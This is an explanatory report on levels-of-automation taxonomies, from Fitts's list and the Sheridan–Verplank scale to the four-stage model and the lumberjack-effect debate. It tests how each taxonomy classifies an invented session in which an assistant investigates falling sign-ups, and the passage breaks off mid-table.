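# Levels-of-automation taxonomies and their proposed replacements for AI assistants

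## What a level of automation is, and the assistants it is asked to describe

A level of automation is a position on a scale of how much of a task a machine does and how much a person does. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything, with mixtures in between, such as a machine that proposes an action and waits for someone's consent. These scales grew out of an older problem called function allocation, which is deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine. Engineers and psychologists developed them for machines with a narrow purpose (aircraft, underwater vehicles, later cars), and people now apply them to AI systems that will attempt almost any office task.

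### Fitts's list

Researchers who study function allocation usually trace their field to a study of air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded ten psychologists, under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to plan research for a future control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) gave an eleven-item list of what people and machines each do better than the other.

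| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a large store of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
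| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some of these entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, blindfolded and disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an automatic pilot would have reacted much sooner. Other entries were closer to informed opinion. The group called judgement a "nebulous" ability, and its case for human inductive reasoning (forming a general principle from many observations) was partly that nobody had yet built a machine that could do it. The comparison covered only machines that existed at the time, and the group warned that it could not foresee what engineers would build later.

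Taken literally, the list is a procedure for breaking a task into functions and assigning each one to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) describe this reading in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, but doubt that the 1951 group meant anything so mechanical. The group also said that a designer has to weigh money, training, loss of skill and the length of a controller's working life.

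The 1951 chapter itself shows a gap in the procedure. Once the machine does the routine work, the person's remaining job is largely to watch it, and watching machines is not among the eleven items. Fitts and colleagues thought people did this badly, because long stretches of inactivity make them inattentive and a controller who must take over in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic for some time beforehand. They concluded that machines should generally monitor people. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

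De Winter and Dodou collect further objections from later critics, several of which concern what the list omits: motivation, the organisation around the task, and functions that either a person or a machine could do acceptably and might pass back and forth. Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected more fundamentally that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, because a new machine changes the work around it and people then turn out to be good and bad at different things. Nehemiah Jordan raised a paradox in 1963. To compare a person with a machine, one has to describe the person in a machine's terms, and an engineer can eventually build any function that can be described in those terms. Fitts himself conceded much of this in 1962, when he wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

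De Winter and Dodou judge the list more favourably than its author did. They treat it as a theory of how functions tend to be allocated, with machines getting those they perform better, and find that it fits aviation, robotics and cars reasonably well. This seems right for an autopilot, but it works less well for software that performs functions from both the human and machine columns. In 2011 they already acknowledged that machine learning had brought a form of induction into computers. A present-day assistant that reads a firm's records and suggests why customers are leaving is attempting induction, recall and judgement together, whether or not it succeeds. If the person and the machine can both do the work, asking which is better at it helps very little in deciding how they should share it.

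### From a list to levels

The list assigns each function entirely to either people or machines. A few pages earlier, though, Fitts and colleagues had described four possible control systems that differed in their degree of human participation. In one, control is fully automatic and people only build and maintain the equipment. In another, the equipment runs by itself while people monitor it and step in when it fails. In a third, semi-automatic machinery does most of the work, but certain critical functions are reserved for people. In the last, people make the decisions, with better displays, computers and communication links to help them. De Winter and Dodou cite this passage as evidence that the 1951 report already distinguished levels of automation.

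The idea took its best-known form 27 years later, when Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ten ways of dividing work between a human operator and a computer. Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the levels were a response to the view, common at the time, that a system was either automated or not.

A level describes how work is divided between a person and a machine. It does not measure which of them is better at the work or whether the division is a good one. Levels are also only ranks. On a ten-step scale, moving from level 2 to level 3 may not hand over as much work as moving from level 7 to level 8, so averages and differences of levels have no clear meaning.

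Even a bare ranking assumes that arrangements fall in a single order. Some are hard to order. For example, it is unclear whether a system that gathers all the data and leaves the decision to a person is more or less automated than one that makes the decision from data a person typed in. One can stipulate an answer or use more than one scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses several, grading four stages of work separately.

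### Automation, autonomy, assistants and agents

Automation is a machine's doing work that a person did before or could do. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. A system can have much of one and little of the other, though writers often use the words interchangeably. A pocket calculator automates nearly all of a long division but does nothing until someone presses a key. A thermostat runs all winter with nobody near it but automates only one very small job.

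In this report, an assistant is a general-purpose system, built on a generative model, that a person directs in ordinary language. A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce text, code or images. An agent is an assistant that also uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A tool is a function the system can call to fetch information from elsewhere or change something there.

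In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of "agent". They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. If software chooses each of its steps but stops for permission before every one, it directs its own process but is hardly independent. Calling such a system an "agent" therefore does not establish how much it does by itself.

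### Four jobs for a taxonomy

People want to use a taxonomy of levels for at least four purposes: to describe a system, predict how people will perform with it, prescribe a design, and communicate with users or regulators. A scheme can serve one purpose well and be useless for another, and a fair amount of the disagreement over levels comes from judging a scheme by a purpose it wasn't designed for.

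A scheme for describing systems needs definitions clear enough that two informed people would place the same system at the same level. It must also distinguish arrangements that differ in who does what. Several airlines wrote a strict hierarchy of levels into their cockpit policies and found that it did not work, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning recount in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and many combinations had no natural place in the hierarchy. The airlines gave up the rigid levels and told pilots to choose whatever combination suited the situation.

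To be useful for prediction, a level should help a designer anticipate speed, errors, workload or situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested this with a simulated control task. When person and computer generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either generated them alone. When the computer took over choosing among the options, operators had less workload and better situation awareness, but performance rose only slightly. A designer therefore cannot assume that results improve or decline steadily along the scale, because an intermediate arrangement can be worse than both of its neighbours.

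Researchers dispute whether such findings apply to skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning selected the four experiments whose participants were not students from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18, and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. They report 15 rank correlations between the extent of automation and some outcome, of which 12 are zero. Five studies are too few to establish that levels have no effect on experts, and Jamieson and Skraaning allow that the predictions may hold for simple laboratory tasks. Still, these studies are the closest to real work, and designers can draw little guidance from them.

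Prescription means telling a designer which level to build. Parasuraman and colleagues explicitly set out to do this, offering their model as an "objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far, with the effects on human performance as the main criterion. Their prescriptions can be no better than their predictions of those effects. Sheridan and Verplank never intended their levels as design guidance, according to the O'Reilly textbook, but critics faulted them for not providing it. Practitioners have not always found levels of automation useful for design. Jamieson and Skraaning report that a speaker at a 2014 petroleum engineers' workshop, whose committee had spent five or six meetings on the concept, asked whether anyone in the room found it useful for automating drilling, and nobody did.

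Communication makes different demands on a taxonomy, because a crude label can still give people the right expectations. The six driving levels of the standards body SAE International are the obvious example. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as a simplified abstraction that stakeholders agreed on, and doubt that such a compromise is an adequate basis for regulation. Users of assistants also need to know what to expect. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which users misjudged when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. A scheme communicates well if those users could have learned from it what the system was about to do and what it left to them.

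### The sign-up session

Schemes are easier to compare when they all have to classify the same piece of work, so here is an invented example. A product manager notices that fewer visitors are signing up for her firm's service. She asks an assistant with access to the firm's database and code to find out why sign-ups fell and to fix the problem.

- **Episode A.** The assistant lists three likely causes: a new address check that rejects valid entries, confirmation e-mails that land in spam folders, and a drop in visitors from advertising.
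- **Episode B.** It drafts a database query to count how many people abandon the form at each step. She edits the draft so that it leaves out test accounts belonging to staff.
- **Episode C.** It asks whether it may run the query. She approves, and it runs the query.
- **Episode D.** While she is away, it rewrites the address check in a test copy of the code, runs the tests, and reports to her afterwards. She did not approve this particular change in advance; it had only her original request to go on. The live service stays as it was, and she can discard the test copy.
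- **Episode E.** It stops to ask her a question. A looser address check would make signing up faster but would let more bad addresses into the database. Does speed or data quality matter more to her?

All five episodes are ordinary for assistants of late 2026. These systems write queries and working code from a plain request, run both using tools that can access a firm's systems, and continue through many steps without new instructions. They can also stop partway to ask for permission or for a preference the request left out.

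## The Sheridan–Verplank ten-level scale

The ten levels began as one table in a 188-page report on underwater robots by Sheridan and Verplank, of the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms to search for, recover and handle objects, and it covered the control hardware and programming languages then available.

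### The undersea problem

By the late 1970s, divers were nearing the maximum depth at which they could work, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. A crewed submersible protects the people inside, but its pressure hull and life support make it expensive. The alternative was a teleoperator, a vehicle that a person controls remotely, with sensors and often a mechanical arm. But teleoperators' cameras showed little in murky water, their arms were slow and clumsy compared with a human hand, and signal delay and noise made them harder to control.

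Some seabed jobs are always the same and suit fixed automation, but many are different each time, and in 1978 nobody knew how to build a robot that could handle those without an operator. Sheridan and Verplank proposed supervisory control, in which a computer on the device senses, decides and acts alone for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from afar and occasionally reprograms it or takes direct control. The levels of automation let a designer get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

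T. L. Brooks was building a system of this kind, called SUPERMAN, for a thesis at the same laboratory. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position, and entered commands to grip, turn half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set force when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program moved the arm back, opened the jaws and tried again. A second routine put the loose nut in a box. The operator could interrupt at any time by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

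### Two versions of the ten levels

Two different lists circulate as "the Sheridan–Verplank scale". One is the table in the 1978 report. The other is a shorter list that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000, and it is the one most people cite. In paraphrase:

| Level | 1978 table | Short list printed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person takes all decisions and actions |
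| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
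| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in good time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The same, but it tells the person only if asked | It informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The same, but it tells the person only if it decides the person should know | It informs the person only if it decides to |
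| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The 1978 table contains more than these descriptions. Beside each one are two columns, one for human functions and one for computer functions, with arrows between them to show what passes from one to the other. Level 5 looks roughly like this:

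| Human functions | | Computer functions |
|---|---|---|
| | | Gets the options |
| | | Selects an action |
| Approves the action | ← | |
| | → | Starts the action if the person approved |

The short list describes the same level in a single sentence, in which the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves. A reader can tell that the human makes the final decision, but has to infer that the computer also found the options and chose among them. The columns show explicitly who does each of these tasks.

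At other levels the two versions differ in substance. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a study of software that extracts information from documents, describes the lowest levels of the original as a person doing the whole process until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. That suits undersea work, where the machine always does the physical part. The nut program is close to this level, because the operator chose every step in advance and the computer only carried them out. On the short list, the computer does nothing at level 1 and already makes suggestions from level 2 upwards, so there is no longer a level at which the person decides and the machine executes. Yet this is one of the most common ways to use an assistant, as when someone types an exact instruction, such as "rename these files by date", and the software does it.

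The middle of the scale changed too. The 1978 table has no level at which the computer narrows many options to a few. Its level 3 already includes a recommendation, which does not appear on the short list until level 4.

Later copies differ even more. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an oil-industry reference page, has a revised version with eight levels. At its level 8, the computer does everything autonomously, while at level 8 on the short list, it reports when asked. In a table for air traffic controllers on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the computer suggests "many alternative ways" of doing the task at level 2, where the short list requires a complete set. Saying that a system is "at level 3" or "at level 8" therefore means little unless the writer names the list.

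### Sharing and trading control

In the same year, Sheridan and Verplank drew another set of distinctions, which is much less well known than the levels but in some ways suits assistants better. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time. They trade control when the person hands a task to the computer, which then does it alone. Intervention is a trade that returns control to the person.

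The computer can play two roles under each arrangement. When control is shared, it may relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend the operator by enabling performance the person could not reach alone. When control is traded, it may back up the operator in case the person fails, or replace the operator altogether. Sheridan and Verplank admitted that they had no quantitative theory to support these categories, but they had found them useful for thinking through what kinds of computer aid to build into an experimental system.

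Unlike a level, these categories record what happens when control passes between the person and the computer. SUPERMAN had a separate takeover state for this. While the program was running, the remote arm moved but the operator's control arm did not, so at takeover the system had to resolve the difference in their positions before the person could steer. The product manager in the sign-up session is in a similar position when she returns after Episode D. She has to find out what changed in the code while she was away before she can usefully direct the next step.

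Researchers later studied the timing of exchanges of control between person and computer as a variable separate from the level of automation. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a doctoral dissertation, examined giving control to one or the other for varying lengths of time. Two systems can operate at the same level when the computer is in control but differ greatly in how often it is in control.

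### What the scale puts in order

On the short list, levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer passes on, falling to one at level 4. Levels 5 and 6 differ in permission, with the computer acting at level 5 only if the person agrees and at level 6 unless the person objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person hears afterwards, since the computer always finds the options, selects one and carries it out. *Do's and Don'ts for Human and Digital Worker Integration* (2020) divides the scale in a similar place, with levels 2 to 4 as recommending and levels 5 to 10 as executing with less and less human oversight.

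The scale therefore uses one number to record who generates the options, who selects one, who carries it out, and who is told. This is a problem if a level is supposed to measure how much of the task each party does. If the assistant in Episode D rewrote the address check exactly as before but reported only when asked, it would move from level 7 to level 8, although each party would do the same amount of the programming as before.

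The upper levels are defensible because a person who is never told what a machine did cannot correct it or undo it. But on this defence, the top of the scale ranks human control, meaning a person's ability to stop the machine or reverse its actions, while the bottom ranks how much of the deciding the machine does. A machine can do most of the deciding and still leave a person in control. For example, a spelling corrector that silently fixes typing errors sits near the top of the scale, but it poses little threat to human control because anyone can switch it off.

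The scale also lets the person approve or veto what the computer proposes, but never the reverse. Yet a machine can veto a person, as the traffic-control equipment that Fitts and colleagues recommended would have done. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025), a taxonomy of work with generative AI, adds a reversed version of the scale to cover such cases. In one half of the resulting scale, the AI has the right to decide and people contribute options, approval or a veto. In the other half, a person has that right and the AI may approve or veto. This changes the numbering, so human approval becomes automation level 4 instead of 5. In both halves, as in the original scale, one party decides and the other supplies options, consents, objects or is informed.

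*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) coded 36 papers on the ten-level scale. The papers describe systems that help people explore data through interactive charts, and in each system both the person and the software can take the initiative. Only five of the ten levels appeared. Twenty papers described systems that offer a few options, and none described a system above level 7, at which the system acts and then informs the person. Levels 8 to 10 may well be more common in other fields, since software designed for joint exploration would hardly hide its actions from its user. The crowding at one level is a more serious problem, because when more than half of a varied group of systems receive the same code, a designer can learn little from the code about how they differ. One system also offered several options in one part and a single recommendation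 in another, so it had no single level.

### Four functions in place of one ladder

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* offered an alternative in 1999 that separates the questions. Endsley and Kaber split a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. For each function, they recorded whether the person, the computer or both did the work. They then named and ordered ten of the resulting combinations.

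| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
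| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Batch processing, in which the person decides and the computer carries out the decision, was missing from the short list but returns here. Reporting no longer affects the level. The four entries in each row are more informative than the level number, and a reader who ignored the ranking would lose very little, because the order is not a steady transfer of work. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over generating options completely, but selecting goes back to the person. Whether that is a step up depends on how much one thinks generating matters compared with selecting, which the table does not settle.

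Kaber, in *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, applied the taxonomy to the MD-11 airliner. His team sorted the aircraft's flight-control functions into monitoring, planning, decision-making and control action. For each mode of the automatic flight system, they worked out whether the pilot or a computer performed each function and matched the pattern to a level. Most of the modes were low on the scale, and often they helped the pilot only with carrying out control actions. To study the higher levels, the team had to imagine an expert system in the flight computer that would generate flight plans, evaluate them and choose the best. The four functions can therefore describe an existing system in useful detail, but the analysis took a lot of work. The team had to study pilots' manuals, consult experienced pilots and draw up a hierarchy of functions. The MD-11 also had a fixed set of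 modes, whereas the division of work between an assistant and its user can change from one sentence to the next.

Endsley and Kaber tested their levels of automation with thirty people doing a simulated task, in which the automation failed several times and the participants had to take over. Of the four functions, having the computer implement the actions helped people most in normal operation. But when the automation failed, people who had not been implementing the actions themselves recovered less well. The best division of work therefore depended on how often the automation failed, which a level does not specify.

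The most awkward result for assistants is that joint generation of options did worse than either party alone, because many people use them to generate things jointly. The result is limited evidence about assistants, though, because the study had only thirty participants for many conditions, and they were controlling a process that kept changing while they thought. A product manager editing a draft query can take as long as she likes. The result is still a good reason to test joint work before assuming that it combines the strengths of both.

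### Coding the sign-up session

Three of the five episodes fit the ten-level scale, more or less.

| Episode | 1978 table | Short list | Endsley and Kaber's functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lists three likely causes | 2 | 3 | Computer generates; nobody has selected yet |
| B. Drafts a query, which she edits | None | None | Both generate |
| C. Runs the query after she approves | 5 | 5 | Both select; computer implements |
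| D. Rewrites the check, then reports | 7 | 7 | Computer generates, selects and implements |
| E. Asks whether speed or data quality matters more | None | None | None |

Episode C fits the scale best, because the assistant proposed an action and waited for consent, as level 5 describes. Episode A is level 3 on the short list, because the assistant narrowed the possibilities to a few, but level 2 on the 1978 table, because it recommended none of the three. Both levels fit Episode A loosely. The scale's options are actions, but the assistant offered explanations of what went wrong, each of which only suggests an action.

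Episode D matches level 7 because the assistant did the whole job and then told her. It would also be level 7 if the assistant had rewritten the live service and reported afterwards, though most firms would regard the two very differently. The scale doesn't account for what an action affects or whether someone can reverse it. Episode D also contains dozens of smaller choices about which line to change and which test to run, and she will hear about only some of them. Coding each choice separately would put some at level 8 or 9.

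Episode B has no level because the person in these lists can pick an option, approve it, veto it or ignore it, but cannot change it. Coding the episode as level 4, because the assistant suggested one query and she was free to do something else, would treat her edited query as if she had rejected the draft and written her own, when most of the text is still the assistant's. Older descriptions of joint creative work fit the episode better. *Do's and Don'ts for Human and Digital Worker Integration* describes a scheme by Biles in which one party generates alternatives and the other selects or modifies them, and a further pattern in which both keep modifying each other's creations. Episode B fits the first pattern, and would fit the second if the assistant went on to revise her edit. Endsley and Kaber's functions can also record it as joint generation, though they cannot show who contributed what.

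Episode E does not fit any of the three schemes. The assistant has asked the user what she wants the address check to achieve, and it will use her answer to choose among designs, including some it may not have generated yet. If she says that data quality matters more, that answer should also guide later changes to the form. A coder could call this level 3 by treating a strict check and a loose one as two options on offer, but the assistant has not asked her to choose a check. None of the ten levels includes a computer that needs to learn the person's goals, and Endsley and Kaber's four functions begin with monitoring displays, after someone has already decided what counts as a good result.

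Both gaps follow from what the 1978 table was for. Its title limits it to a single elementary decision, and each row describes work that consists of choosing from a set of options, which already exists or which someone can fetch, and then acting. That fairly described a person directing an arm on the sea bed. The operator wanted the nut off the bolt, and SUPERMAN did not have to find out whether that was the right goal. In the sign-up session, the manager begins with a complaint about falling numbers, and much of the work is finding out what there is to decide. Her edit in Episode B changes the options, and her answer in Episode E changes how to rank them.

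## The four stages of automation and their levels

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens extended the levels to the work before and after a decision. They describe a system by four levels, one for each stage of a task, instead of a single level.

### Four stages, each with a level

The stages roughly follow the way a person handles information, from noticing something to acting on it. A hospital ward can illustrate all four.

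| Stage | What the machine takes over | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensing, sorting and filtering data | Highlights unusual readings but displays them all | Displays only the readings it has picked out |
| Analysing information | Combining data into an assessment | Plots the trend in a patient's temperature | Names the likely illness |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing what to do | Lists possible treatments | Picks one treatment |
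| Carrying out an action | Doing it | A pump gives a dose that a nurse starts and stops | A pump gives the whole course by itself |

The level of automation at one stage is largely independent of the levels at the others. A machine can make the whole diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or the reverse. The ten-level list applies mainly to the third stage.

The four-stage model also covers exact instructions, which have no level on the short list. When someone types "rename these files by date", the system has a high level of automation at the action stage and almost none at the earlier stages.

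The four stages divide tasks differently from Endsley and Kaber's four functions. Parasuraman and colleagues combine generating and selecting options in the decision stage, but split monitoring into two stages, collecting data and making sense of it.

### Choosing a level for each stage

The model is also a design procedure. A designer first asks which stages the machine should take over and picks a provisional level for each. The designer then estimates what those levels would do to the people who work with the system. Parasuraman and colleagues made this the primary test, and it covers four things:

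- mental workload, or how much attention and effort the job demands;
- situation awareness;
- complacency, which is a person's failure to check a machine because it has usually been right;
- skill loss, as people stop practising what the machine now does.

If a level does badly on these criteria, the designer changes it and checks again. The designer then applies the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors, and may change the levels again as a result.

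Suppose a hospital is considering a pump that chooses its own doses. The pump would reduce the nurses' workload, but nurses who no longer set doses may be slower to notice that a patient is getting worse, stop checking the pump, and eventually forget how to calculate a dose. The designer could lower the decision level, so that the pump proposes a dose and a nurse confirms it, while leaving the action level high. An overdose can kill, which is another reason to keep the nurse's confirmation even if the pump is very reliable.

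The procedure is sensible, but it has no rule for weighing one criterion against another. If a higher level of automation reduces both workload and situation awareness, the designer has to judge which effect matters more. The designer also needs experiments to find out how much each level affects people.

### Degree of automation is only a partial order

Researchers comparing experiments need to know which of two systems is more automated, and this is harder to judge when each system has four levels, one for each stage. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey set out rules for combining the levels into a single ranking, the degree of automation. The degree rises with a higher level at the same stage or the same level at a later stage, so a system with higher levels at more stages ranks above one with lower levels at fewer stages.

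These rules rank many pairs of systems but not all. Suppose that each stage has levels from 0 (manual) to 3 (fully automated), and consider two systems for a hospital:

| | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| System Q | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

P names the illness and then lists treatments for the doctor to choose from. Q plots the readings, leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, and then picks the treatment. P has a higher level than Q at the earlier stage but a lower one at the later stage, so neither ranks above the other under these rules. A system with levels 3, 3, 3 and 0 would rank above both, and a fully manual ward below both. In mathematics, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

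Adding up the levels doesn't mean much, because levels are only ranks. The totals also depend on how much each stage counts, and the model doesn't specify weights. P and Q both score 7 if all stages count equally. If the decision stage counts double, P scores 8 and Q scores 10, and if the analysis stage counts double, P scores 10 and Q scores 8. Onnasch's team admitted that a comparison of this kind would need a scale with measurable distances, and they doubted that anyone could build one.

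The rule about later stages is also doubtful. Taken literally, it ranks software that only renames files on command above software that makes a complete diagnosis, because acting comes after analysing. Onnasch's team assumed that automation of a later stage usually comes with automation of the earlier ones. That was reasonable for the experiments they reviewed, but not for an assistant that will carry out any exact instruction someone types.

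### The lumberjack effect

With this ranking, Onnasch and her colleagues could pool experiments that used very different machines. They found 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation, and none contained an unrankable pair like P and Q. They expected more automation to help while it worked and hurt more when it failed, a trade-off called the "lumberjack effect" after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

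Few of the studies reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with ranks. Within each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and separately by outcome, giving two conditions different outcome ranks only if the difference in outcome was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. A pair of conditions agrees if the more automated one has the higher outcome and disagrees if it has the lower. Leaving aside a correction for ties, tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs, so tau is 1 if all three agree and about 0.33 if two agree and one disagrees.

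The team then averaged tau across studies for each outcome:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task, while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload that participants report | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
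| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All five averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for them is very uneven. The tests were one-tailed, so they checked for an effect only in that direction. This is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but it halves the p-value. With two-tailed tests, only the gain in routine performance would have met the usual 5 per cent threshold. Results also differed between studies. Two of the 12 workload studies found that reported workload rose strongly with more automation, and four of the 11 on situation awareness found no effect. And because the team ranked outcomes by significance, a designer cannot work out from a tau of 0.51 how much faster or more accurate anyone became.

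The result most relevant to the four-stage model came from six studies that compared support for analysis with support for decisions. In these studies, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch's team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine starts choosing actions for them, perhaps because choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation. They advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in deciding and acting. If this boundary between analysis and decisions is real, it is a good argument for grading the stages separately. But the team looked for it after seeing the main results, and the −0.90 is based on very little data, since at most three of the six studies had measured performance after a breakdown.

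Only three of the 18 studies used experts in realistic simulations, which Jamieson and Skraaning thought was too little evidence for complex work. Their doubts had built up over several experiments. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a talk subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", listed simulator studies going back to 1997.

### A test with nuclear plant operators

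Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped operators run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. Eight crews worked with a manual version and with three increasing degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close and the crews had to respond.

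The crews handled these failures no worse at higher degrees of automation, and their situation awareness improved on the measure the experiment used. But in their own ratings, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to performance than to these ratings, and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

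Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, joined by Angelina Sebok, replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues agreed that the meta-analysis had lacked real operators in complex settings, but raised five objections to the new study.

1. The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, and one would expect a working aid to help people manage a fault in the plant.
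2. The measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
3. The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning discounted them.
4. With eight crews, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.
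5. It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare performance in normal conditions with performance in a failure.

The first and last objections seem decisive against the broad conclusion, because the experiment measured neither side of the trade-off: the routine benefit or the cost of losing the automation. It does support a narrower conclusion, that crews with a highly automated aid did not get detectably worse at handling trouble in the plant. That is somewhat reassuring for designers of procedure systems, but the evidence is weak because only eight crews took part. Wickens and colleagues left open whether the effect occurs in real workplaces, and that still seems right given these two pieces of evidence.

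The dispute also shows that "failure" can mean that the automation stops working, that it gives wrong advice, or that the thing it helps to manage breaks. In the sign-up session, these would be an assistant that goes offline, an assistant that miscounts the people leaving the form, and a sign-up service that crashes. The meta-analysis measured performance after a failure only when the automation broke down completely. When participants followed bad advice without noticing, it counted that as a loss of situation awareness. A plausible wrong answer is probably a greater danger to an assistant's user than an outage, so the situation-awareness result is more relevant than the result for performance after a failure, although it only just reached significance.

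Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, accepted that models built on human information processing, such as the four stages, may not describe what operators in complex systems do. If so, better experiments on the four stages would not be enough, because parts of the work outside the stages would also affect the results.

### All four stages at once

In the *Ergonomics* commentary *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) used the four stages to describe what is new about generative AI. Older automation usually took over one or two stages of a particular job, but generative AI, they argue, automates all four at once and in almost any subject. It responds to a question by gathering the relevant facts, putting them together, choosing an answer and setting out what to do.

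Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes with generative AI. They point out that researchers established the effect with trained operators in bounded domains, while nearly a billion people, most of them untrained, now use generative AI for anything they like. However, most of the trained operators in the 18 studies were students who had practised a laboratory task.

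The fourth stage of the 2000 model is carrying out an action, such as running an infusion pump. Pak and colleagues call it "action specification". The change in wording matters because a text can specify exactly what someone should do even if no one does it.

Suppose the product manager had asked only for advice, and the assistant had replied in one paragraph that the new address check was rejecting valid addresses and that she should remove a particular rule. That reply would cover all four stages as Pak and colleagues define them, but only three under the 2000 definitions, because somebody would still have to remove the rule. She would also still have a chance to notice if the advice was wrong, which a high level of action automation takes away.

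For some requests the distinction disappears. If she asks for an announcement to customers, the text is the product, so writing it is the action, though sending it is a separate one. Whether a paragraph completes the fourth stage therefore depends on where the task ends, which readers can't tell from the paragraph alone.

### The sign-up session, stage by stage

Grading each stage separately gives every episode some kind of code, which the ten levels could not do.

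| Episode | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Lists three likely causes | High, if it read the code and records itself | Medium: three candidates | Manual | Manual |
| B. Drafts a query, which she edits | Not yet | Low | Both contribute | Specified, not carried out |
| C. Runs the query after she approves | High: the query fetches the counts | None | Medium: she approves | High |
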